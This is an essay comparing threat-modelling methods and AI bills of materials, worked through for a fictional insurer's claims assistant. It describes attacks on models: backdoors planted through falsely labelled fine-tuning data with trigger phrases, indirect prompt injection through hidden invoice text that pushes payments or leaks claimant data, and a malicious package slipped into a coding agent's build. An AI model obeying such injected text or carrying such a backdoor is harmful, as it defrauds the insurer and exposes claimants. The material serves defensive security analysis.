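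The second half of the guidance describes eleven threats and gives most of them a "traditional parallel". Some of the parallels are good: a poisoned model on a public site resembles malware in an app store, and a backdoor planted by an outside training company resembles a compromised software update. These support the view that AI is software, because security teams already know how to respond to bad updates. Other parallels are strained, such as the one for model extraction, which combines "read-only tampering" with information disclosure and ends in a question mark.

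Marshall and colleagues also say that it is still easier to compromise the software beneath a model than to attack the learning layer directly. That judgement was reasonable in 2019 but is much weaker for a language model that reads documents from strangers. A dishonest claimant can attempt prompt injection with a word processor, whereas breaking into the insurer's server takes skill. Lai and Spring's advice to secure the ordinary software first needs the same qualification.

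### STRIDE-AI

Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, apply STRIDE's six threat types to the assets of a machine-learning project, such as raw data, labelled data and trained models. Their method, STRIDE-AI, uses failure mode and effects analysis, a technique from aerospace and other engineering fields. For each asset, the team records the asset's purpose and dependencies, then lists the ways it could fail. The team then identifies the security property each failure would break and matches that property to a threat type. Loss of integrity, for example, corresponds to tampering.

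Mauri and Damiani had to redefine the security properties to suit machine learning. Availability usually means that a system responds when needed. In STRIDE-AI, a model's outputs must also serve their intended purpose, so a model that promptly returns useless answers does not count as available.

Their definition of confidentiality for training data is more exact. Let F be a model trained on a dataset, and let F′ be a model trained on the same dataset with one entry, e, replaced by a random one. The dataset is confidential if, for every e, someone who observes F can infer no more about e than they could by observing F′. If the insurer's model reveals more about a claimant when that person's claim was in the fine-tuning data, the data isn't confidential.

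The worked example is a solar-power company that wants to predict equipment failures. A card at each power station signs the sensor readings and sends them to the company, which adds labels and passes the data to an outside platform for training. Mauri and Damiani decide that the training data needs integrity and authenticity, so they look for tampering and spoofing. An attacker could tamper with the data by injecting invented readings or by flipping the labels on real ones. The signatures prevent the first attack but not the second, because the company adds the labels after the card signs the readings. An analyst who saw "signed data" on a diagram might have ruled out tampering altogether. The contractor's labels could likewise be false even if the insurer's claims were intact.

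This is one example, and the method's inventors worked through it themselves without comparing the results with those of ordinary STRIDE. Someone also has to know how models fail before a team can list the failures. Mauri and Damiani accept that no team will list every failure at the first attempt, and they advise updating the list as research advances.

### Objections and replies

A language model receives data and instructions in one stream, so a line on a diagram can't keep them apart. Microsoft acknowledges this and tells teams to treat the software that assembles the model's input as a security boundary, mark outside text as untrusted, limit what tools can do and require human approval for risky actions. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, because the database enforces the distinction. A language model, however, may still follow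 instructions in text marked as untrusted. The payment tool's limit applies whatever the model writes, so the insurer should rely more on the limit than on the marking.

STRIDE can represent this problem if the analyst draws enough boundaries. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) splits tampering into two categories because an attacker's data can enter where software builds the model's input or where it runs tools. The insurer's diagram needs a boundary at both points.

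Threat modelling can be extended to machine-learning models even though nobody can read a model's weights as they would read code and work out what it will do. Threat modellers work mainly from a system's design, and their diagrams have always included people, who are also hard to predict. Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* suggests thinking of an AI system as a very new, very junior person. Companies already limit how much a new employee can pay out, and they could limit an AI system in the same way. Microsoft exaggerates how much has changed when it says traditional threat modelling assumes that teams can mitigate risks completely, since Shostack's 2008 account allowed teams to accept some risks.

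Limits on damage don't cover everything, though. Rejecting drafts above the invoiced sum would stop an inflated payment, but it wouldn't stop a backdoored model from recommending payment of a fraudulent claim at exactly the invoiced amount. The handler would be the only remaining safeguard, and the insurer bought the system so that handlers could spend less time on each claim.

The third difficulty is that one poisoned source can affect many parts of a system. A false web page might enter a developer's training data, alter the weights, survive the insurer's fine-tuning and influence a payment. Checking one element at a time is a poor way to find this path. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) cites a study of power-grid monitoring equipment in which STRIDE was effective for individual components but could miss threats that arise only from interactions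 between them. The healthcare threat model examined data crossing eight trust boundaries and assumed that data moving within a boundary was secure. Poisoned data breaks that assumption because it can arrive intact from an authenticated supplier and then move within the boundary.

Defenders of STRIDE have reasonable answers. *TRACE* (2026) notes that teams can apply the six types to interactions instead of elements. They can also draw an attack tree, which starts from an attacker's goal and branches into the ways of reaching it, as the healthcare researchers went on to do. With either technique, the insurer could trace a false label from the contractor to the fine-tuned weights and on to a payment, but it couldn't trace the false web page because the developer hasn't published its training data. The insurer can only write "unknown" beside the model's training data on its own diagram and limit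 what the model can cause to happen.

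## The case for attack catalogues and methods made for AI

An analyst working only from STRIDE could easily miss four of the ten threats in the insurer's table, because finding them took some knowledge of machine learning. People who favour methods made for AI think a security team shouldn't have to supply that knowledge from memory. They want catalogues of known attacks on models, and procedures for working out which apply to a particular system.

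The best argument for these catalogues and methods is that a model learns its rules from data, so anyone who can add to the data can affect the rules. In ordinary software, programmers write the rules, and an attacker has to change the code to change them. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) use "contribute" for the power to add to an asset without being able to read the rest of it, and they consider this power "uniquely prevalent, and devastating, for AI". Someone who publishes a web page that a developer later collects can contribute to a model's training data without breaking into anything, so an analyst looking for unauthorised changes has no reason to consider that person.

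Training can also leave confidential data where a diagram of the live system won't show it. For example, the insurer's fine-tuned weights retain traces of old claims.

Attacks on learning can also strengthen one another. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, study collusion between attackers. Someone who poisons the training data can make a model memorise more of it, which helps a second attacker with membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). An attacker who sends thousands of queries in search of an input that fools the model could also sell the answers to someone building a copy of it. The paper predicted several unexplored combinations and confirmed five by experiment. An analyst who judged poisoning only by its effect on accuracy would underrate it. However, Duddu and colleagues also criticise earlier surveys for treating each risk in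 isolation, and a catalogue that lists attacks one at a time can have the same fault.

### The main catalogues

The best-known catalogue is ATLAS, from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting in or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and some techniques have more specific sub-techniques. MITRE also publishes mitigations, and case studies that list the techniques used, in order. To use ATLAS, an analyst takes a technique, asks whether an attacker could carry it out against the system, and then looks at what the attacker could do next.

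CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* traces the catalogue to a 2020 matrix, which MITRE relaunched under the present name in 2021. It has grown quickly since. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 release had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. An anonymous web page titled *MITRE Corporation* gives 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques for early 2026. EC-Council, which trains security staff, lists 16 tactics, 170 techniques (probably including sub-techniques), 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. CyberDefenders names ATLAS 2026.05, last modified on 27 May 2026, as the current release, but MITRE now publishes monthly, so newer ones have probably followed.

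*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with 16 companies that produced much of this growth, as well as a filter that sorts techniques by maturity. MITRE calls a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if somebody has shown it against a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A small team could sensibly begin with the realized techniques, but the others still matter, because a victim may never notice a well-made backdoor, and an unnoticed attack can't be recorded as an incident.

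The consultancy Thoughtworks values ATLAS mainly for its vocabulary. In *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), it reports that teams without shared terms often overlook security risks or reduce them to box-ticking. This modest claim is easy to believe of the insurer, where data scientists say "label noise" and security staff say "tampering" about the same spreadsheet.

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning sorts attacks by the attacker's goal: to make the system unavailable, to make it give wrong answers, to extract private information or, for generative AI, to get round the limits on misuse. It also reviews defences and their weaknesses. Analysts can use it to settle what a term means and what an attacker would need. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) object in *FRAME* that the taxonomy leaves system owners to decide which threats to deal with first.

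OWASP, a non-profit known for its list of ten serious risks to web applications, publishes similar lists for AI. The first four entries in its 2025 list for applications built on language models are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, the supply chain, and poisoning of data and models. A separate list for agents, published in December 2025, includes hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory. Each entry has example scenarios and advice on prevention, and a programmer can read a whole list in an afternoon. The order of entries reflects the contributors' judgement and doesn't measure how often attacks happen.

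Google introduced its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023 as six broad principles, such as extending existing security controls to AI. It later added a map of 15 risks to data, infrastructure, models and applications. The map shows where each risk enters the system, where an attacker could exploit it and where somebody could reduce it. It also separates the work of model creators from that of model users. This helps the insurer, which creates a fine-tuned model but only uses the embedding model.

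MAESTRO is a threat-modelling method for systems of agents. Ken Huang published it in 2025 through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Its seven layers are the foundation model, data, agent software, infrastructure, monitoring, security controls and the wider collection of agents that a system deals with. Analysts list the threats in each layer and then have to work out for themselves how threats could cross layers. For example, a false document in the data layer could make an agent misuse a tool.

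| Catalogue | What it covers | What an analyst gets | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Attackers' behaviour against AI systems | Techniques by stage, with case studies and mitigations | How likely a technique is to work on a given system |
| NIST's taxonomy | Attacks on predictive and generative AI | Definitions and a review of defences | Which threats an owner should handle first |
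| OWASP's lists | Ten risks for language-model applications and ten for agents | Short checklists with scenarios and advice | Most attacks on purely predictive models |
| SAIF | Risks from data collection to the finished application | A map of risks and controls, split between creators and users of models | Records of actual attacks |
| MAESTRO | Systems of agents, in seven layers | Lists of threats within and across layers | A way to score them |

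### Three threats to the claims assistant

The insurer can look up three of its threats in ATLAS.

| Threat | ATLAS technique | What the entry prompts the analyst to ask |
|---|---|---|
| A backdoor in the downloaded weights | AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) | Could the file have been malicious before it arrived? |
| False labels from the contractor | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) | Who could later supply a trigger? |
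| Hidden text in a repair invoice | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | What else could the hidden text make the model do? |

MITRE lists supply-chain compromise as a way of getting into a system, and its sub-techniques include compromised hardware, software, data and models. The analyst who took "tampering" to mean an intruder replacing the stored weights would see from this list that the supplier's own file may already be compromised. The list would also lead them to consider the labelled claims and the Python packages, which outsiders supply too.

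The entry on poisoning makes a more interesting difference because it covers false labels as well as altered data and connects both with backdoors. The insurer had considered that a contractor's employee might mark fraudulent claims as payable, but not that the employee might do so only for claims containing a particular odd phrase and then sell the phrase to claimants.

The insurer had planned to have a second person relabel a sample, but a sample large enough to find careless labelling may be too small to find a deliberate backdoor. Suppose the employee falsified 20 of 4,000 labels and the insurer relabels a random 200. Each false label has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of catching none of them is about 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%.

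ATLAS covers the hidden text under its sub-technique for indirect prompt injection, so the analyst doesn't need to work out why an authorised upload is dangerous. It also lists data leakage from language models, which can point the analyst to further damage. The same white text could instruct the model to copy other claimants' details from the retrieved documents into its summary, and a limit on payments wouldn't prevent that.

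The insurer can't use ATLAS to find out whether its particular download has a backdoor, or to decide how much effort to spend on the possibility. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tried to make uncertainty about whether a backdoor is present manageable, and Shapira and colleagues tried to use a score to decide how much effort to spend.

### Working upwards from assets

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel describe the usual way of using ATLAS as top-down. The analyst takes one attack and checks whether an attacker could complete each step of it against the product. To do this, the analyst has to see every environment the attack passes through, and has to go over the product again for each new attack. The insurer can't see inside the developer's training environment, so it would get stuck near the start when checking most backdoor attacks.

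Their method starts with eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, the criteria for validating or monitoring a model, the results of doing so, and hyperparameters (settings that developers choose for the model and its training). An attacker can have nine capabilities over an asset. Four are ways to read it: inspecting all of it, inspecting part of it, inferring its properties indirectly, and observing only whether and how often the system uses it. Four are ways to write to it: making arbitrary changes, making limited changes, influencing it through a related asset, and contributing to it without reading the rest. The ninth is withholding it from its users.

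The analysis has five steps:

1. For each stage that the team controls, list the assets and record what capability each known vulnerability would give an attacker.
2. For each component from outside, state what capabilities an attacker may already have had over it, and justify the assumption.
3. Break each known attack down into the minimum capabilities it requires, and store the result in a knowledge base.
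4. Compare the attackers' capabilities with the attacks' requirements.
5. Choose mitigations for the attacks that are possible.

Step 4 is a yes-or-no test. An attack is possible if each of its requirements is satisfied by at least one capability from the first two steps. A stronger capability also satisfies a weaker requirement. The team can reuse the set of capabilities when researchers discover a new attack, and the knowledge base for its next product.

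The main example is an image filter for online advertisements. To exploit a backdoor in it, an attacker must be able both to contribute training data that teaches the model a trigger and to make limited changes to later inputs, so that a forbidden advertisement can carry the trigger. If the team can't prevent either of these, it might have a second model check the filter's decisions.

An attacker's capability usually weakens as it passes from one asset to another. An attacker who can make arbitrary changes to part of a dataset can make only limited changes to the whole, and one who can rewrite a model's training data can influence the model but not rewrite it. With these rules, the insurer can reason about the downloaded model without seeing inside the developer's systems. For example, if the developer collected text from the open web, the insurer can assume that outsiders could contribute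 to the training data.

The second requirement shows that the wording of the knowledge base can wrongly rule out an attack. A claimant has complete control of an invoice, but the invoice is only part of the text that reaches the model. Under the method's rules, the claimant can therefore only "contribute" to the input, which is weaker than making limited changes to it. A strict comparison would rule out the backdoor, even though a trigger phrase in an invoice would work. The requirement suits an image filter, whose input is a single advertisement. For the claims assistant, someone who understands backdoors would need to lower the requirement to "contribute".

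Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues accept several reasons for trusting an outside component: a record of its provenance, the supplier's reputation, or wide use and study by others. Reputation is good evidence that a supplier guards its own servers, but much poorer evidence about web pages the supplier collected in good faith. Wide use is reassuring only if some users have looked for the problem, since a backdoor with a secret trigger would cause no trouble in normal use. Even so, writing "we trust this developer because..." beside a component lets the insurer check later whether the reason still holds, and lets other teams using the same model start from the same assumption.

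The paper applies the method to two systems. In a company's document-retrieval system, it found that the vector database was well protected but that clever prompts might get past the filter around the language model, which an experienced analyst would probably have guessed. The second example, an agent that writes and compiles Rust code, is more revealing. An attacker publishes a malicious package with the same name as one of the company's internal packages and gets the agent to add that name to a project. If the agent doesn't specify the private registry, the build may download the attacker's package. The attack works through the agent's instructions, the project files and the build process, so a team that examined only one of them could miss it.

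Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues don't measure whether teams find more threats this way than with STRIDE or ATLAS. They have built software that automates the comparison in step 4 but give no results from it. Step 3 relies on somebody knowing the attacks, so the method can't replace a catalogue. The researchers recommend using the two together.

### Scoring risks with FRAME

Shapira and colleagues, at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, designed FRAME for owners who know their system well but don't know the research on attacks. The owner chooses one type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers 33 questions, which ChatGPT has first rewritten to fit the owner's description of the system. Eleven are about how much harm various outcomes would do. Eighteen cover conditions that make attacks easier or harder, such as how easily this attacker could alter the training data. The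 last four are about the type of model, task, data and field.

Software then takes each attack from a prepared list, looks up the conditions the attack depends on and the harms it causes, and finds the success rates researchers have published for similar attacks on similar systems.

1. Feasibility, F, is the product of the owner's scores, each from 0 to 1, for all the conditions relevant to the attack. FRAME calculates it separately for digital attacks and for physical ones, such as a sticker on a road sign.
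2. FRAME takes the logarithm of F, after adding a tiny number to avoid the logarithm of zero, and rescales it to N, so that the most feasible attack on the list gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0.
3. The success rate, R, is a weighted average of published results, in which closer matches count for more.
4. Likelihood is L = N × R for each mode. The two combine as L = 1 − (1 − L_digital) × (1 − L_physical).
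5. The risk score is S = 10 × L × I, with a maximum of 10, where I is the impact.

The paper's formula for I has a mistake. It gives I as the product of (1 − s) over all the attack's harms, where s is each harm's severity score between 0 and 1, so I falls as the harms get worse. It should rise, as Shapira and colleagues write in the next sentence. One possible correction is 1 minus that product. Another is the product of (1 + s), which can exceed 1 and would explain why they needed to cap the final score at 10. For an attack with a likelihood of 0.4 and a single harm of severity 0.75, the printed formula gives a risk of 1, the first correction gives 3 and the second gives 7.

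Another difficulty is that the rescaling in step 2 always gives some attack a feasibility of 1, even on a system where every attack is hard. The scores can rank the threats to one system, but a 6 for one system and a 3 for another don't show that the first is in more danger.

The success rates come from papers published since 2010 in selected conferences and journals. ChatGPT extracted the details, and the researchers checked 50 records by hand and found an average accuracy of 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications and cybersecurity for 21%, so fairly few cover language. Researchers also tend to publish successful attacks, tested under conditions they chose, so the rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve.

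Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six systems used by different organisations. The systems scored customer reviews, classified malware in email, steered mobile-phone traffic, ranked images by quality, directed satellite beams and judged the relevance of products. Developers and researchers who worked on each system answered the questions and then said whether they agreed with the five threats FRAME ranked as most serious. Three experts on attacks against machine learning also read the description and results for each system, discussed them and filled in a joint questionnaire.

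For the review-scoring system, the attacker was someone posing as a buyer. FRAME gave its highest scores, 5.984 and 5.593, to two ways of writing reviews that the model would wrongly rank highly. Attacks that slowed the system down scored 2.849 and 2.737, and copying the model scored 2.682. The owners agreed with this order because false rankings would damage the site's credibility, while users or administrators would soon notice delays. Across the six systems, the experts rated FRAME's overall accuracy at an average of 9 out of 10. For individual attacks, they rated the accuracy of the score at 9.2 and relevance at 8.9.

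The marks are weaker evidence than they seem. The experts judged FRAME's ranking without first making their own, and a plausible list is easy to agree with. Independent rankings would have been a better test of what FRAME had missed. Three people also gave a joint answer for each system, so the study has one opinion per system rather than three. The study didn't compare FRAME with a team using ATLAS, and none of the six systems writes text or operates tools as the claims assistant does.

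The experts suggested adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, since monitoring is more likely to catch an attacker who sends many.

The researchers also showed how a defence could lower the scores. To rescore an attack after adversarial retraining (training the model on examples of attacks), they multiplied its old risk score by its new success rate. At a success rate of 30%, the score of 5.984 fell to 1.795. But the old score already included the old success rate. If retraining cut an attack's success rate from 60% to 30%, the risk should halve, but this calculation would cut it by 70%. An owner who relied on it would overestimate the benefit of retraining.

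For a deployer, the hardest part may be answering FRAME's questions. One is how easily the attacker could compromise the training data, with five answers from "very easy" to "very hard" and none for "don't know". The insurer can answer for its own labelled claims but not for the text the downloaded model was trained on. It could run FRAME once with each extreme answer and compare the rankings. If the ranking changed, the insurer would know that the missing fact was worth asking the supplier about.

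### Coverage of the development pipeline

In June 2025 the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, considered SAIF, ATLAS, OWASP's work on generative AI, and Microsoft's AI Security Bug Bar, a guide to classifying flaws in AI products. It concluded that such security frameworks typically concentrate on threats to deployed models and pay too little attention to weaknesses introduced during development. In particular, it found too little about model provenance, cryptographic checks that nobody has altered a file, and the risks of pre-trained models from untrusted sources.

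Google and Microsoft helped found the coalition, so this is partly self-criticism, which makes it more credible. But the comparison takes up less than a page and doesn't assess the frameworks one by one. The published document has an unfilled placeholder where it should direct readers to further material.

ATLAS already had techniques for supply-chain compromise and poisoned training data, and OWASP's 2025 list ranked the supply chain third and poisoning fourth, so the coalition was wrong if it meant that the frameworks leave the supply chain out. Its criticism is fairer as a complaint about depth. An entry may list malicious pre-trained models as a risk without giving a deployer much help in finding out whether a particular model is malicious.

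Later versions partly answer it. The anonymous summary of early 2026 mentions a new ATLAS technique, "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool", which an attacker carries out before the victim deploys anything. OWASP's list for agents has an entry on agent supply chains, and Google has donated the data behind its risk map to the coalition. MITRE's mitigations include verifying AI files, keeping an AI bill of materials and recording where datasets came from.

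Most of the recent effort seems to have gone elsewhere, though. Cunningham and Dotter report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies, and they single out agents and language models as the areas of expansion. They don't mention provenance or integrity checks. This emphasis is understandable, since companies are deploying agents quickly, but it leaves much of the coalition's complaint unaddressed.

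More entries would help only up to a point. The insurer now knows from ATLAS that somebody could have poisoned its model before the download, and it can record an assumption about how likely that is. To replace that assumption with a fact, it would at least need to know which base model and datasets the developer used, and it doesn't yet.

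## The case for starting with a bill of materials

Supporters of bills of materials think the insurer should have collected those facts first. Analysts will overlook a component that nobody has written down, whether they use STRIDE or the Intel researchers' method. If an update has connected the insurer's document-management software to an unlisted hosted model, a longer catalogue of attacks won't help anyone find that model.

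A list also helps with threats discovered after the analysis. If researchers announced a backdoor in a popular base model, the insurer could search the list for the model's name instead of asking each team.

The claim that nobody can model threats to unlisted components is too strong if taken literally. The insurer could write "some language model from outside" on its diagram and still decide to reject drafts above the invoiced sum. But without knowing which model it was, the insurer couldn't look up published tests of it or notice that two of its systems depend on the same base model.

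### From SBOMs to AIBOMs

The idea comes from ordinary software, which programmers build largely out of other people's packages. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of a program's components, including the components inside other components. In December 2021, a flaw in a free Java package called Log4j became public. The flaw, known as Log4Shell, let attackers run their own code on a server by getting it to log a certain line of text. Log4j was in a huge number of products, often because programmers had added another package that contained it, and many organisations spent weeks finding out where they had it.

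The US government had begun to promote such lists a few months earlier. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, traces the policy to an executive order of May 2021. The order directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to publish minimum elements for an SBOM, which it did that July. The minimum covered only top-level dependencies, the components that programmers add directly, so an SBOM could have met it and still left out a copy of Log4j that came inside another component.

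CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which 17 other agencies co-authored, replaced the NTIA document on 29 July. It has 17 data fields, ten of them new, and an SBOM should now cover every component at any depth. The new fields include the component's licence, a signature from the SBOM's author, and a hash, which is a short string calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file.

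CISA wants the list to be good enough that if a newly reported flaw is in a component that isn't listed, the recipient can conclude that the flaw doesn't affect them. AI makes this demanding standard harder to meet. The rules let an SBOM's author leave out files that aren't code, which could include a file of weights in a safe format, because it contains only numbers. CISA counts AI systems among possible components and mentions model cards as a source of further useful data, but it adds no fields for models or datasets. The insurer could read these rules as letting it list every Python package in the claims assistant and omit the language model.

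Lai and Spring argued in 2023 that SBOMs should include AI models and the data they depend on. Such a list is called an AI bill of materials, or AIBOM. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes similar lists for hardware and cryptographic software.

### The G7's seven clusters

BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, and its G7 partners outlined an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which groups the elements into seven clusters.

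| Cluster | Number of elements | Main elements |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the list, when and with what tool; its version and signature; which components contain or derive from others |
| System level properties | 9 | The system's name, producer and version; its components; how data flows between them and what the system does with it; its intended use |
| Models | 13 | Name, identifiers, version, producer, hash and licence; capabilities, limitations and lineage; architecture; training methods |
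| Datasets properties | 10 | Name, identifier, hash and licence; content and sensitivity; provenance, including collection and labelling; statistics |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system; a link to a list of its hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls; certifications; the producer's security policy; a link to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security measures, such as robustness; operational measures, such as uptime |

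The working group describes the elements as "not mandatory" and says they create no requirements or standards. The elements supplement those of an ordinary SBOM, because an AI system is still software. Even after filling in all seven clusters, the insurer would still need an SBOM for its Python packages.

The system cluster's data-flow element covers traffic between components, calls to outside services and messages between agents. A threat modeller with this information could draw most of a data-flow diagram and would only have to add the trust boundaries.

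Lineage gets less attention than it deserves. The group puts it inside the model description, along with the model's capabilities, known weaknesses and software dependencies. If suppliers write that description as ordinary prose, a program looking for every descendant of a suspect model will have to search through the text. The element for a dataset's dependencies has a similar fault. Its definition covers both the software used to make the dataset and any earlier dataset it came from, but its examples mention only labelling tools, filtering tools and dataset management. Suppliers might therefore fill it in differently, with one naming a parent dataset and another a spreadsheet program.

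### How CycloneDX and SPDX record models and datasets

The G7 document doesn't specify how to write these facts in a file. Most people who exchange SBOMs use one of two open formats, OWASP's CycloneDX or the Linux Foundation's SPDX. Both now have fields for AI.

In CycloneDX, a model is a component of the type "machine-learning-model". OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, uses the language model Qwen-7B as an example. The record lists Alibaba Cloud, which built the model, as the manufacturer and Hugging Face, which distributes it, as the supplier. The model's identifier combines the name of the hub, the owner, the model and a commit hash, a string that the hub's version-control system assigns to each saved change. Developers don't always number the versions of their models, so the commit hash also serves as the version. The record can also list every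 file in the model's repository and mark the list as complete.

A section called "pedigree" lists the model's ancestors, the models it was fine-tuned, compressed or converted from. Each ancestor can have its own AIBOM, so a reader can follow the chain back as far as people have recorded it. The AIBOM's author can describe a dataset inside the model's own record, which suits private data or a filtered extract. The author can instead record the dataset as a separate component and link the model to it, as CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* does for a fictional speech model. Separate records make it easier to find every model trained on the same data.

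The guide's examples also show how easily an author can leave something out or choose a doubtful value. One example describes another company's modified version of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It names Meta's model as the ancestor but gives no commit hash for it, so a reader can't tell which version the company started from. The Qwen-7B example gives the training approach as "supervised", although by the guide's own definitions "self-supervised" better describes a model that learned by predicting text. The format allows only one value for this field, but a typical language model goes through several kinds of training.

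SPDX's AI profile covers models and AI software, and its Dataset profile covers a dataset's preparation, characteristics and means of access. The AI fields include the model's type, field of use, limitations and energy consumption. To conform with either profile, a record must link each model or dataset to exactly one declared licence, which is the one the publisher claims, and exactly one concluded licence, which is the one the record's author has decided applies.

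Keeping the two apart is sensible because many models on Hugging Face have a permissive label but no licence text. The same distinction would be useful for lineage. An uploader may name a parent model on the model card, or an investigator may identify one from the weights. These claims differ greatly in strength, but recording them in a single field makes them look alike.

### A shorter list

Authors can record far more in these formats than most will ever know, and the G7 elements don't specify how much is enough. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, criticises the G7 document on these grounds. Friedman led US government work on SBOMs at NTIA and then at CISA, so he has seen what made companies adopt them, though he also has a stake in the idea.

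Their main complaint is that the G7's 48 fields (the document's own lists contain 50) can't serve as a minimum because none of them is mandatory. A supplier could skip any of them and still claim to have followed the guidance. This criticism is fair, but voluntary guidance can still set a minimum if it states which fields a list needs before a customer should accept it as complete. CISA's elements do this without creating new requirements, and the G7 document doesn't.

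Friedman and Leiserson also think some of the fields are too open-ended for software to process. The G7 group's examples of "security controls" range from encryption to physical controls and filters on prompts, so two suppliers with identical systems could give honest answers that no program could compare. The "model input-output properties" field has the same problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* quotes Friedman as having "liked a lot" of the clusters but finding many hard to measure or to define consistently across organisations. He and Leiserson would like industry, researchers and users to agree on the fields in an open process, as those groups did for SBOMs. Government experts wrote the G7 document among themselves.

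The memo proposes a shorter list as a starting point for that discussion. Each field should be easy for a supplier to fill in and should help people respond to supply-chain threats, and different organisations should fill it in consistently. The list has 18 fields, nine for datasets and nine for models, and the supplier must add a full SBOM for the system's software.

| Purpose | Fields for each dataset | Fields for each model |
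|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name; version or date; location | Name; version or release; identifiers |
| Integrity | A hash or an equivalent | A hash or an equivalent |
| Governance | Sensitivity; licence | Licence |
| Provenance | Direct supplier; creator; supporting documents | Supplier; original developer; lineage; supporting documents |
| Left for later | Origin of the underlying data; lineage; country of origin; processing history | Role in the system |

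Friedman and Leiserson leave country of origin for later because developers often assemble datasets from sources in many countries, so no single answer would be accurate. They also defer processing history, meaning how people cleaned, filtered and added to the data, because it has no settled definition yet and someone who receives the data afterwards may not know what was done. These are good reasons to wait, since even a willing supplier would struggle to answer in a form that others could use.

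The reasons for postponing dataset lineage are weaker. The memo cites difficulties with identification, versions and integrity, but model lineage raises much the same difficulties and is on the list. Dataset lineage also matters in practice. Li and colleagues found that datasets can inherit test problems through intermediate sources, and with a lineage field, a developer would at least know where to start looking. Friedman and Leiserson seem undecided themselves, since their appendix offers model legislation that would have officials consider 21 fields, including all four dataset fields that the memo postpones.

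When a supplier can't or won't provide a fact, Friedman and Leiserson want it to keep the field and record the gap explicitly as a "known unknown". Many of the largest developers treat training data as a trade secret, so the provenance fields would otherwise be empty for the models that people use most. If the gap is recorded, a customer can see exactly what is missing and doesn't have to wonder whether anybody asked.

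CISA's 2026 rules for SBOMs improve on this by requiring an author to say whether it doesn't know a fact or is withholding it. CISA made the change after organisations complained that "known unknowns" was ambiguous. AIBOMs should adopt the same distinction, because the insurer can press a developer to disclose dataset names it is withholding, perhaps by offering to sign a confidentiality agreement, but not names it never recorded.

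### An AIBOM for the claims assistant

A shortened version of the insurer's AIBOM might look like this. Larkmoor and its models are fictional, as is the insurer. "V" marks an entry the insurer can verify itself, "T" one it must take on trust, and "U" one it does not know.

| Component | Name and version | Hash | Supplier and maker | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model | Larkmoor-8B-Instruct, commit 4f2a91c (V) | 9c41…e07b (V) | A model hub (V); made by Larkmoor (T) | Fine-tuned from Larkmoor-8B-Base (T) |
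| Larkmoor's training data | "Public web text and licensed data" (T); version withheld (U) | Withheld (U) | Larkmoor (T); original sources withheld (U) | Withheld (U) |
| Labelled claims | claims-labels, 3 March 2026 (V) | 52d8…19ac (V) | The insurer's archive, with the contractor's labels (V) | 4,000 past claims (V); who or what chose each label (U) |
| Fine-tuned model | claims-model 1.3 (V) | e6b0…774f (V) | The insurer (V) | Downloaded model and labelled claims (V) |
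| Embedding model | "embed-large" (T); exact release (U) | No access to the file (U) | Outside provider (V); original developer (U) | Unknown (U) |
| Document index | Snapshot of 6 October 2026 (V) | b17e…c052 (V) | The insurer and claimants (V) | Insurer's documents, claimants' uploads and the provider's vectors (V) |
| Python serving stack | 140 packages, in a separate SBOM (V) | One for each package (V) | A public registry (V); the packages' maintainers (T) | Dependencies in the SBOM (V) |
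| Payment tool | Version 2.8 (V) | 0a93…d4e1 (V) | The insurer's developers (V) | The insurer's code history (V) |

A "V" in this table means only that the insurer can check the hash of the downloaded weights against the one on the hub. A match shows that the insurer has the same file as the hub, but not that the file is safe. If someone planted a backdoor before the upload, the hashes would still match. The insurer has only the model card as evidence of who made the model and which parent model it came from, unless somebody checks a signature or compares the weights.

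The list helps the insurer work out which of its systems a newly reported flaw affects. If researchers found a backdoor in Larkmoor-8B-Base, searching the insurer's servers for that name would find nothing, because the insurer never downloaded that model. The lineage column, however, links it to the claims assistant. For a flaw in a Python package, the insurer can check the separate SBOM, which vulnerability scanners can search automatically.

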